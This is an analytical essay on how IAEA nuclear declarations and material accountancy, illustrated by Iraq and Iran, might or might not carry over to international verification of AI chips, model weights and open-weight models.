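# Where nuclear-style declarations break down for AI: material accountancy and the limits of counting hardware

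## What a nuclear declaration contains and what it rests on

A nuclear declaration is a government's formal report of its nuclear material and nuclear work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states are turning civilian nuclear programs to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, have two layers. The older layer, the comprehensive safeguards agreement, requires a state to measure and account for its uranium, plutonium and thorium. The newer one, the Additional Protocol, extends reporting to related research, buildings, equipment factories, mines, exports and long-term plans.

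People who want international rules for artificial intelligence (AI) often point to this system. In September 2026 a candidate for United Nations secretary-general called for AI regulation similar to that of nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Later that month the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and for a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Such a body would probably start by collecting declarations, whose value would depend on whether anyone could catch a false one. In the nuclear case, the means to do that are mostly in the first layer.

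### Accounts of nuclear material

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires every member state without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The model for these agreements is a 1971 text, INFCIRC/153 (Information Circular 153). It covers all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, whereas an earlier IAEA system, reprinted in *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), covered only the material and plants that a particular supply deal or submission brought under it.

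Nuclear declarations focus on material rather than scientists, designs or factories. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) explains that the drafters saw getting the nuclear material as the main hurdle to making a bomb, so they wanted the system to verify holdings of it and detect any diversion in time. Inspectors who know where all the material is need to know rather little about everything else.

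The agreement's objective is the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, and "timely" depends on how long the state would need to convert the material into weapon-usable form. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) describes the procedure. The state sets up a national accounting system. Within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, it sends the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material, and within 60 days it sends design information on its facilities. It divides its facilities into material balance areas, drawn so that operators can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. Operators record each movement and periodically count and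 measure what they have. IAEA inspectors take their own measurements, and comparing the recorded stock with the physical stock shows whether material is missing.

This bookkeeping is called material accountancy, and its record is good. Rosenthal and colleagues wrote in 2010 that no significant diversion had occurred under an NPT safeguards agreement, and they credited the robustness of the system. Another possible explanation is that a government that wants a bomb, and knows the Agency measures its declared stock, has good reason to leave that stock alone and build a second program in secret.

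### The lesson of Iraq

Iraq carried out undeclared nuclear work while under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. It had declared three facilities (two research reactors and a fuel fabrication laboratory), all at the Al Tuwaitha research center. Inspectors' routine access was limited to agreed "strategic points" inside those facilities. After the 1991 Gulf War, a Security Council resolution gave the Agency far wider rights, and its inspectors learned that Iraqi scientists had separated plutonium, converted uranium into several chemical forms and operated electromagnetic enrichment equipment in other buildings at the same site. Iraq also had larger plants at undeclared sites around the country.

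Iraq broke its agreement by concealing nuclear material. Yet a surprising amount of the program, as Rosenthal and colleagues reconstruct it, lay outside anything Iraq had to report:

- Iraq correctly declared the uranium concentrate that it had bought from Niger and Portugal, and did not misuse it. It also produced more than 100 tons of concentrate itself, at Al Qaim, and fed this to a secret conversion plant. Full accounting begins only when uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment, so the Agency received no information about the domestic supply.
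- Workshops that made and tested centrifuge parts handled no nuclear material, and so fell outside the agreement.
- Foreign suppliers shipped power supplies, centrifuge components and plant designs to Iraq, and no rule required anyone to notify the IAEA.
- A state owed design information on a new plant only 180 days before it brought in nuclear material. Several large Iraqi plants were well advanced in construction and had not reached that point.

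Safeguards specialists call a declaration correct if what it states is true, and complete if it omits nothing that should be declared. The accounts had been a good test of correctness but hardly tested completeness. In February 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that directs the Agency, affirmed that comprehensive agreements entitled and obliged the Agency to verify both, but the Agency had few tools for verifying completeness. The IAEA later named Iraq, and then North Korea, as the cases that showed the need to look for undeclared material and activities. A committee open to all member states negotiated a remedy between July 1996 and April 1997, and the Board approved it in May 1997 as the Model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540.

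### What the Additional Protocol adds

Article 2 of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997) lists what a state must report, and Article 3 sets the deadlines. In the table, "yearly" means by 15 May for the previous calendar year, and "180 days" is counted from the protocol's entry into force unless the table gives another starting point.

| Subject | What the state reports | When |
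|---|---|---|
| Research | Location and general description of state-backed fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material; also private research on enrichment, reprocessing and certain wastes, as far as "every reasonable effort" allows | Within 180 days, then yearly |
| Nuclear sites | The use of each building, its contents if these are not obvious, and a map | Within 180 days, then yearly |
| Equipment manufacture | Scale of operations at each location engaged in any of 15 listed activities, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes | Within 180 days, then yearly |
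| Mines | Location, status and estimated capacity of uranium mines and of uranium and thorium concentration plants, with total national output | Within 180 days, then yearly |
| Raw uranium and thorium | Quantity, composition and use, above thresholds that start at 10 metric tons of uranium and 20 of thorium for the country as a whole | Within 180 days, then yearly |
| Exempted material | Quantities and uses of nuclear material that the Agency has exempted from safeguards | Within 180 days, then yearly |
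| Certain wastes | Location and further processing of waste that contains plutonium or high enriched uranium and is no longer under safeguards | 180 days before processing; changes of location yearly |
| Exports | Identity, quantity, destination and date for each shipment of listed equipment and non-nuclear material | Quarterly, within 60 days of the quarter's end |
| Plans | Approved plans for developing the fuel cycle over the next ten years | Within 180 days, then yearly |

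The Iraqi case explains most of the rows. The map of every building is a response to Tuwaitha, the mines row to Al Qaim, and the manufacturing and export rows to the centrifuge workshops and their foreign suppliers.

The level of detail is modest. According to the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), a state with five nuclear sites would normally start with a set of twelve declarations. It writes "Nothing to Declare" under any heading where it has nothing to report. The same guidelines describe the declarations as a balance between the value of extra information and the cost of supplying it. Rosenthal and colleagues note that the equipment lists leave out dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The lists include only equipment so specialized that its presence alone is informative.

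For mine output, stocks of raw uranium and thorium, and one class of exempted material, the protocol also states that the information "does not require detailed nuclear material accountancy". The state may give estimates for the exempted material.

### What inspectors may do with it

Article 4 provides that the Agency "shall not mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" what a state reports under Article 2. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in the second volume of the *Review*, trace this provision to the first layer, the comprehensive agreements. Those agreements require the Agency to reach a technical conclusion for each material balance area, usually every year, and some governments thought it did so by rote, without asking whether the effort was worthwhile. They did not want this repeated at research institutes and private factories. The Agency's staff did not object.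 They observed that Article 2 information was "largely qualitative", so they would not have handled it that way anyway. Nobody defined "mechanistically" or "systematically", and some delegations could not tell the two apart. Rosenthal and colleagues infer that visits under the protocol should not resemble checks of accountancy data, which aim at a statistically sound conclusion on every material balance.

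The Agency's analysts check the declaration for internal consistency and compare it with the state's material accounts and with outside information, such as reports of procurement or the results of environmental sampling (the analysis of dust, water or soil for traces of nuclear work). If they find an inconsistency, the Agency asks the state to explain it. The Agency normally does this before requesting a visit, and it must not draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to respond.

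Visits under the protocol are called complementary access, and Articles 4 and 5 set different rules for different types of place. On nuclear sites, and at mines and other declared locations with nuclear material, the Agency may visit selected places without prior suspicion to assure itself that nothing undeclared is going on. At research centers without nuclear material and at equipment factories, it may visit only to resolve an inconsistency or a question about whether the declaration is correct and complete. If the state cannot provide access there, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the Agency by other means. Anywhere else in the country, the Agency may at first only take environmental samples. It must give at least 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours when inspectors are already on a site for other work.

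These distinctions came out of a long argument. Japan, Brazil and several other states wanted inspectors to have access only to resolve questions and inconsistencies. Australia, Sweden, Greece and others replied that the Agency also needed to confirm that a state's declared program was consistent with its holdings of nuclear material and its capacity to produce it. The compromise gave inspectors fairly broad access where nuclear material is present and required a reason for access everywhere else.

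### Why the declaration cannot stand alone

The expanded declaration supplements measured accounts, and its drafters did not design it to work without them. Legally, the protocol attaches to a safeguards agreement, whose provisions continue to apply wherever they are compatible with it. The Agency's staff told the negotiating committee that a state without a safeguards agreement could not conclude a protocol, because the protocol would not be a stand-alone instrument, and no delegation objected.

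The legal arrangement was partly a convenience, because the drafters did not want to repeat clauses on amendments and disputes that were already in the older agreements. For AI, the more important dependence is on evidence, because the Agency can test a declared figure by comparing it with measured ones. Suppose a state declares that its mines yield 200 metric tons of uranium a year. That figure is hard to dispute on its own, and the state does not have to support it with detailed accounts. But the concentrate has to go somewhere, and once it is pure enough for fuel or enrichment, it enters the measured accounts. If those accounts show 120 tons arriving each year, and exports and stockpiles do not explain the rest, the Agency has grounds for a visit to resolve the inconsistency.

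Some of the protocol's checks work without the accounts. When one state reports an export of reactor equipment, the Agency can ask the importing state to confirm it, and a mismatch is a reason to investigate even if nobody has measured any uranium. Satellite images and trade data can also contradict a declaration. These checks can direct suspicion to a particular place, but they do not supply a total that should balance. The Agency therefore has little to test a false declaration against if it is internally consistent and no outside source contradicts it.

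The five states that the NPT recognizes as nuclear powers also have Additional Protocols, although they have no obligation to account to the IAEA for all their material. Their declarations serve a different purpose, and nobody reads them as evidence that the five have no weapons programs. Britain, France, Russia and China tied their commitments to dealings with states that have no nuclear weapons, and the United States excluded information and locations of direct national security significance.

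### What an AI declaration might list

Today's leading AI models depend on accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of training and running such models. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Companies install accelerators by the thousand in data centers, buildings that supply electricity, cooling and fast connections between the chips. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, against example data until the model's output improves. The finished weights are stored as a file. Running the model means passing a request through the weights to get an answer. The same chips can usually do both.

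Engineers measure compute, the amount of calculation, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Compute can also mean the capacity to calculate, in FLOP per second. For example, 10,000 accelerators that can each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second deliver about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if they run at 40 percent of that rate for 100 days.

Chips look like the natural starting point for an AI declaration, for much the same reason that nuclear material did in 1971. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls them "the fundamental substrate of AI development". It also uses the compute in a model's initial training as a proxy for danger, arguing that the science of AI safety is too undeveloped to support a more direct test. INFCIRC/153 had a firmer basis for its choice of nuclear material, because no one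 can build a nuclear weapon without fissile material.

An AI version of Article 2 would be easy to write. A state could report its publicly funded AI research, a description of each building on each data-center site, the scale of operations at factories that make accelerators or the machines for producing them, its exports of chips and its plans for new data centers. The protocol's access rules would be harder to carry over. None of these places holds a measured substance, so they resemble the nuclear system's research centers and equipment factories, which inspectors may visit only if they already have a question. The best questions tend to come from accounts of a kind that AI does not yet have.

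*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to apply the nuclear tools to AI. Krawec takes no position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". She goes through 24 tools that the IAEA's safeguards department uses to evaluate states and looks for a counterpart to each in both model development and compute. She then rates feasibility by technical difficulty, the need for cooperation between governments, political will, and time.

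Krawec's feasibility ratings for the tools range from high to low. A shared database of news, papers, patents and shipping records on AI rates high because independent researchers could build one without anybody's permission. Voluntary reporting rates in the middle. AI companies already publish documents about their models' abilities and risks, and they could add summaries of compute use or announce that they have taken part in outside audits, but they could stop whenever they wished. In a "hardware inventory report", developers or data-center operators would confidentially send a central authority a detailed list of the chips, host processors, server boards, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment in use at a data center. Krawec considers the idea sound but rates its feasibility low because it requires an international body with the power to compel companies to report, and no such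 body exists.

That objection concerns who could demand the list. A separate question is whether the authority could tell a true list from a false one. Krawec derives the hardware report from the physical inventory listing, the itemized statement of all nuclear material in a facility or material balance area. That listing is an accountancy record, which belongs to the first layer and has little in common with the general descriptions that Article 2 calls for. The Agency checks it by using its figures in an evaluation of the whole material balance and comparing them with inspectors' measurements. A chip inventory has the same form as the listing, but to be checkable in the same way it would need a comparable calculation behind it. It would also have to cover accelerators in crates, not just those "in use", because a nuclear listing includes material that no one is using.

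Whether such a calculation is possible depends on conditions that nuclear safeguards specialists can mostly take for granted. Nuclear material is conserved, so uranium that leaves one store must turn up in another store, in waste or in a measured loss. Where a reactor consumes uranium and creates plutonium, physicists can calculate how much. A fixed unit, the significant quantity, determines how large a discrepancy inspectors must be able to find. The material's composition reveals a good deal about its use, since ordinary power reactors run on uranium well below 20 percent uranium-235, the level at which the protocol's definition of high enriched uranium begins. Handling the material leaves traces that a laboratory can detect afterwards. The declarants are also stable, because states seldom merge, dissolve or move abroad between annual reports. An AI agreement that relied on declarations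 would need each of these properties to exist in model weights, algorithms, chips, electricity or the companies that own them, or would need substitutes for any that were missing.

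## How a material balance exposes a false declaration

Material accountancy is like stocktaking in a shop. The owner starts from the last count, adds deliveries, subtracts sales and compares the result with what is on the shelves. This is harder in a nuclear plant because the stock may be a solution in pipes or a powder in drums, a few kilograms can matter, and the plant's operator may be the one taking the material.

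Paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153, which the IAEA issued as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), sets the goals of timely detection of diversion and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". Paragraph 29 calls material accountancy a measure "of fundamental importance", with containment and surveillance (physical barriers, seals and cameras) as "important complementary measures". Paragraph 30 requires the IAEA to state how much material is unaccounted for in each material balance area over a specific period, and how accurate that figure is. The result is a quantity with a margin of error, which the IAEA can produce without judging anyone's intentions. The IAEA has since begun to tailor its inspections to each state, but it wrote in 2014 that accountancy and its verification in the field would remain "at the core" of safeguards.

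### Drawing up the balance

A material balance area can be a whole plant or part of one. The Agency relates the area's size to measurement accuracy, since a large area with poor measurements could hide a large loss. A state can ask for a separate area around a commercially sensitive process step. In principle, this lets inspectors compare what goes in with what comes out without studying the process.

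The operator measures material at key measurement points, where its form makes measurement possible. These include the area's inputs, outputs and stores. The operator records the weight of the element itself for each batch, so a kilogram of uranium counts the same whether it is in a gas, a powder or a metal. Records for enriched uranium also give the weight of the fissile isotopes, chiefly uranium-235. The state reports changes in stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur.

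The last physical count, adjusted for every recorded change since then, is the book inventory. The difference between this figure and the next count, usually a year later, is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Take an imaginary plant that makes reactor fuel from uranium enriched to 4 percent uranium-235. Its books for one year might look like this:

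| Entry | Uranium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening physical inventory | 20,000 |
| Receipts | + 100,000 |
| Shipments of finished fuel | − 97,000 |
| Measured waste | − 200 |
| Book inventory at year's end | 22,800 |
| Closing physical inventory | 22,750 |
| Material unaccounted for | 50 |

A 50 kg shortfall means very little at a uranium fuel plant with 100,000 kg of throughput, because powder settles in ducts and every scale and laboratory analysis has some error. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives an expected uncertainty of 0.3 percent for such a plant's balance, or 300 kg at that throughput. This figure is a standard deviation, so about two results in three should fall within 300 kg of zero if nothing is missing. The result can also be negative, when the operator finds more material than the books show.

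In areas that hold only separate, identifiable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies at a reactor, the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be exactly zero. Any other result points to a problem, though it may be only a bookkeeping mistake. AI chips would also be counted as items.

### Why the books should balance

The equation works because uranium and plutonium are elements, and no chemical or mechanical process can create or destroy an element. A plant can dissolve uranium, bake it, press it into pellets or spill it on the floor without changing the number of uranium atoms. Enrichment only sorts the isotopes, so the uranium-235 in the product and the depleted leftovers adds up to the uranium-235 in the feed. This is why the separate account for fissile isotopes is useful. If an operator takes enriched uranium and puts back the same weight of natural uranium, the account for total uranium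 will balance, but the account for uranium-235 will show a shortage.

Nuclear reactions are the exception. In a reactor, fission splits uranium atoms into lighter elements, while some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Paragraph 107 of INFCIRC/153 treats both changes as ordinary accounting entries, with "nuclear production" as an increase in stock and "nuclear loss" as a decrease. Nuclear loss also covers radioactive decay. Plutonium-241, for example, has a half-life of 14.35 years, so a store loses nearly 5 percent of that isotope every year even if nobody removes any.

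Physicists can calculate the size of these entries from the reactor's operating history. INFCIRC/153 lists the "relationship between plutonium produced and power generated" among the data that can support an entry. At some research reactors, the Agency checks the operator's declared power by measuring the temperature and flow of the cooling water and calculating the actual power. A reactor that generated more power than its operator declared could have made plutonium that is missing from the accounts. A plant that dissolves the spent fuel can often check the reactor operator's calculation later by measuring the plutonium.

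### What happens when an operator lies

Suppose a government wants to divert one significant quantity of uranium from the imaginary fuel plant. For uranium below 20 percent enrichment, the Agency defines this as 75 kg of uranium-235, which is contained in 1,875 kg of uranium at 4 percent enrichment. If the operator removes that amount and reports honestly, the closing count falls to 20,875 kg and the MUF rises to 1,925 kg, more than six times the expected uncertainty. To hide the theft, the operator has to falsify at least one entry.

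The simplest lie is to report the closing stock as 22,750 kg anyway. Inspectors then check a random sample of containers. If the plant stores its uranium in 910 drums of 25 kg, the operator must have emptied 75 of them, or filled them with something else. The Agency's formula for the number of drums to check is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of drums, D the number that the operator would have to falsify, and β the acceptable chance of missing all of them. For a 90 percent chance of finding at least one, β is 0.1 and n comes to 28. So inspectors need to check only about 3 percent of the drums, provided that their instrument can tell a full drum from an empty one.

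A more careful thief could take 2.5 kg from each of 750 drums. Almost any drum the inspectors chose would be short, but only by a tenth, which a quick check might miss. Inspectors therefore combine many rough checks with a few precise ones. The operator might also tamper with the scales, so INFCIRC/153 allows the Agency to examine their calibration, watch the operator take samples, and obtain duplicate samples for its own laboratories.

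Another option is to exaggerate shipments, but the receiver also records each one. The receiving plant takes its own measurement, and the balance report lists the shipper/receiver difference on a separate line. In the glossary's example, the shipper reports 100 kg for a drum and the receiver measures 95 kg, a difference of 5 kg. The Agency also matches shipments with receipts, within and between countries, and sends states a statement of the results every six months.

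Two plants under one government could agree on the same false figure for a shipment, but the receiving plant would then have 1,875 kg on its books that never arrived, and its closing count would fall short. A false export is harder still, since it needs another government's help. Understated receipts can also be exposed, because the supplier has a record of what it sent.

Waste is a better hiding place because nobody downstream keeps books on material that a plant has thrown away. The Agency calls entries such as discards, transfers to waste, nuclear losses and corrections "MUF tuners", because an operator can use them to set the MUF to any value if inspectors do not verify them. Waste is also hard to measure, with an expected uncertainty of 25 percent for a separate waste store, against 0.3 percent for the fuel plant. In the example, an extra 1,875 kg of waste would stand out at a plant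 that usually discards 200 kg, but an extra 50 kg might not.

### How much, and how soon

The IAEA's glossary sets the significant quantity at 8 kg for plutonium and, for high enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more), at 25 kg of uranium-235. These amounts allow for unavoidable losses in processing, so they differ from a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction.

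The Agency estimates that a state could turn stolen material into metal parts for a bomb in:

- 7 to 10 days for plutonium or high enriched uranium that is already metal
- one to three weeks for their pure compounds
- one to three months for the same materials in spent fuel
- three to twelve months for uranium below 20 percent enrichment

The estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. They leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon.

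On those assumptions, the time to detection should roughly equal the conversion time, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. In practice, according to *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of high enriched uranium within one month. That is longer than the Agency's estimate for converting the metal or a pure compound. A well-prepared state could therefore finish the parts before an inspector working exactly to schedule noticed the loss. An annual balance on its own would be much too slow.

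### Where measurement error hides a loss

The fuel plant was an easy case, because one significant quantity was far larger than the measurement error. At a large reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel and extracts the plutonium, the error is far larger than the significant quantity.

The Agency's expected uncertainty for plutonium reprocessing is 1 percent. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Even if nobody takes anything, the MUF will often be tens of kilograms above or below zero, so inspectors need an alarm threshold. If they accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in a year without theft, and the errors follow a normal distribution, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg.

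A loss of exactly 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95 percent chance of detection, the true loss must exceed the threshold by another 1.645 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 80 kg, the total is about 3.3 times that, or roughly 264 kg.

| Plutonium taken in a year (kg) | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
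|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 8 | 1 | 6% |
| 80 | 10 | 26% |
| 160 | 20 | 64% |
| 264 | 33 | 95% |

In the second row, taking enough plutonium for a bomb barely changes the chance of an alarm. The operator does not have to falsify the books, because the missing 8 kg becomes part of a MUF that everyone expects to differ from zero. Safeguards specialists call this "diversion into MUF". Inspectors could lower the threshold, but they would then accuse more innocent operators. The Agency generally prefers a stricter false-alarm rate, and its glossary gives 1 percent as an example. At that rate, the loss would have to reach about 318 kg, or 40 significant quantities, for the same chance of detection.

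Better instruments help, but losses are harder to detect at larger plants because the error is a percentage of throughput, while the significant quantity is a fixed weight. With 1 percent uncertainty, an annual balance could detect the loss of one significant quantity with 95 percent probability, at the 5 percent false-alarm rate, only if the plant handled no more than about 240 kg of plutonium a year.

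### More frequent balances, seals and cameras

One remedy is to draw up balances more often. If the same plant did so every month, each balance would cover about 667 kg of plutonium. An uncertainty of 1 percent would then be 6.7 kg, and inspectors could detect a loss of about 22 kg within the month. That is still almost three significant quantities, but far fewer than 33.

The calculation somewhat overstates how easily a theft would be detected. The plant cannot stop and empty its pipes every month, so the operator has to measure or estimate the plutonium inside working equipment, which adds error. A badly calibrated instrument may also be wrong in the same direction all year, and taking more readings with it does not reduce that error. Such an error could conceal the removal of a little plutonium each month more easily than the removal of the same total at once. False alarms also accumulate: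 if each monthly balance has a 5 percent chance of one and the results are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 46 percent. The Agency's analysts look at trends and at the running total of MUF over several periods, because random errors tend to cancel out while a steady theft adds up.

Containment and surveillance are also needed because a measurement describes the material only at the time it is taken, and inspectors are usually absent. INFCIRC/153 limits routine inspection of a reactor or a sealed store to one sixth of a person-year, or 50 days of one inspector's time. An operator could move material while inspectors are away and replace it with dummy items, or borrow drums from another plant for the day of the inspection.

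If a seal on a measured container is intact, and the container has no other opening, inspectors can rely on the earlier measurement. Simple seals have a unique number and markings. More elaborate ones monitor a loop of fiber-optic cable and record every opening. Cameras cover storage areas between inspections, and radiation detectors can register nuclear material passing through a doorway or count spent fuel bundles as they leave a reactor. Inspectors call the result continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where each item is and whether anyone has disturbed it.

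These devices let inspectors at the reprocessing plant check whether any plutonium left by an unapproved route, even if they do not know the contents of every tank to within 8 kg. But a camera is useful only if inspectors know which doors and pipes to watch, which is one reason the Agency checks a plant's design during construction and again throughout its life.

Seals and cameras cannot replace the balance. A broken seal or a failed camera does not prove that material is missing, since the cause may be an accident. The IAEA's last resort is then to measure the material again, which is possible only if inspectors can reach it.

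### Iran: a stockpile that nobody can check

For almost a year and a half, inspectors have been unable to reach Iran's stock of high enriched uranium. The last good figures date from 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. The Agency used its own inspections, Iran's reports and the plants' operating records to estimate that Iran then had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium. This included 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 percent, stored as uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants use. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that. At 60 percent, the 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

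These accounts of declared material were detailed, but they did not establish that Iran had declared everything. On 12 June 2025 the Agency's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over undeclared material and activities. The accounts also did not cover equipment. In February 2021, when Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol and its commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal, inspectors lost access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges. Since then the Agency has been unable to say how many centrifuges Iran has.

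When the attacks began, the IAEA stopped its inspections. The United States bombed three sites on 22 June 2025, and by the end of the month the Agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency. By 30 July the Agency was reminding Iran of the one-month goal and pointing out that a check of the high enriched uranium was overdue. In November it reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the nuclear material at the bombed facilities.

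*NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), the Agency's February report, records that inspectors returned at least once to every undamaged facility except an unfinished power plant that contains no nuclear material. But Iran still allowed no access to the bombed sites. Commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The Agency asked to inspect the tunnels and verify the stock. Iran replied that normal safeguards were "untenable" in the circumstances. The images justified the request, but they could not show whether the vehicles were carrying uranium.

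The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped again. By early June inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. The Agency's report of that month, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), repeats the June 2025 figures to the nearest 100 grams, but adds that the Agency can no longer say how large the stockpile is, what it consists of or where it is. The Agency's report of 1 September used the same 440.9 kg estimate, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The Arms Control Association, in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, considers it likely that the 60 percent uranium survived the strikes of June 2025, which is reasonable, but nobody outside Iran has measured the material since those strikes.

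Little had changed by mid-November 2026. The Associated Press reported that Iran had told the Agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under the threat of attack, but had affirmed a "firm commitment" to resume safeguards once conditions allowed (*Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat*, 2026). Reuters reported that the Agency was "increasingly concerned" about another enrichment plant at Isfahan (*IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran had declared this plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Seventeen months after the declaration, the Agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

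Restoring inspectors' access would not fully restore the accounts. Iran would have to report what remained, and inspectors would have to measure it to establish a new opening stock. They could then compare the total with the June 2025 figure, but some of the uranium may be buried or scattered, and the accounts allow for accidental losses. A shortfall of 42 kg of the uranium enriched to 60 percent would be one significant quantity. If Iran attributed it to the bombing, the Agency might be unable to test that explanation by measuring the loss.

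## Model weights, algorithms and know-how: holdings that copy without loss

If inspectors get back into the tunnels at Isfahan, any uranium that Iran has removed will be missing. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so the company that trained it can still run it, and an inspector who counts the company's holdings will get the same number as before the model was copied.

Suppose the operator of the imaginary fuel plant removed 1,875 kg of uranium and reported honestly, and a thief copied the only weight file in an equally imaginary data center. The year-end accounts would look like this:

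| | Fuel plant | Data center |
|---|---|---|
| Book inventory | 22,800 kg | 1 file |
| Physical inventory | 20,875 kg | 1 file |
| Unaccounted for | 1,925 kg | 0 |

A company that secretly copied its model weights to a partner abroad could still report its own holdings accurately, because copying would not reduce them. Inspectors checking the data center's records would therefore find no false entries.

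Deletion also complicates accounting, because a deleted file does not turn up anywhere else, so a removal in one set of accounts need not match a receipt in another. Inspectors could watch a company erase a copy but could not tell whether it had kept a backup.

Copying is also fast. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), stored at one byte each, fills a file of 1 terabyte, or 8,000 gigabits. A link that carries 10 gigabits per second moves it in 800 seconds, about 13 minutes. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, puts the files of today's leading models at several terabytes, and a 4-terabyte file would take 53 minutes over the same link. The IAEA's one-month detection goal for high enriched uranium would be far too slow for model weights.

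Honest operators also make copies all the time. A model's weights must be in the memory of the chips that run it, so every group of chips used to answer requests holds a copy. If one copy occupies eight chips, an operator with 80,000 chips could hold 10,000 copies in the afternoon and half as many at night, so a declared number of copies would be out of date within the hour.

### Weights that a company keeps secret

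The leading American developers mostly keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access to the models. A declaration could list each such model, its size, the sites that store its weights and the people who can access them. Inspectors could check the list at those sites. They would learn of a copy elsewhere only if someone published it, an employee reported it, a large unexplained transfer appeared in a network log, or an intelligence service found it.

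Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes several thefts from the AI industry, none of them of weights. In 2023 an intruder entered OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information on how the company develops its technology. Linwei Ding, a former Google worker, removed large volumes of confidential files in 2022 and 2023, many about the company's AI chips, and was not found guilty until January 2026. In spring 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. That is as much data as a large weight file, so size alone would not have protected such a file.

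Someone may already have stolen a leading model without the public knowing. The company would still have its own copy, so it might not notice the theft, and if it did, it would have commercial reasons to keep quiet. A thief who sold access to the model would risk customers recognizing its answers, but a state that used it only internally would avoid that risk. Toner also cites a 2024 analysis by the research organization RAND, which found many areas where the leading companies could improve their security immediately. She points out that a thief gets the model's abilities without needing the team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it, and can modify the model freely.

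### Weights that anyone can download

Other developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, publish the weights of some of their strongest models. These are called open-weight models. A declaration of such a model's size and abilities would be easy to check for correctness, because anybody can download the file and test it. But trying to declare who holds the file would be hopeless. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, points out that people can remove a published model's safeguards and run it on private systems that nobody can monitor, and that the developer can never withdraw it.

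How much this matters depends on how good the published models are. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that from January 2026 the best open models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general index of ability, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. One plausible reason is that developers train on public questions, deliberately or not.

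Even for a single model, the estimated lag depends on the test. AISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be five months behind on short cybersecurity tasks, but on a long simulated attack it did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and had not been the leader. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall.

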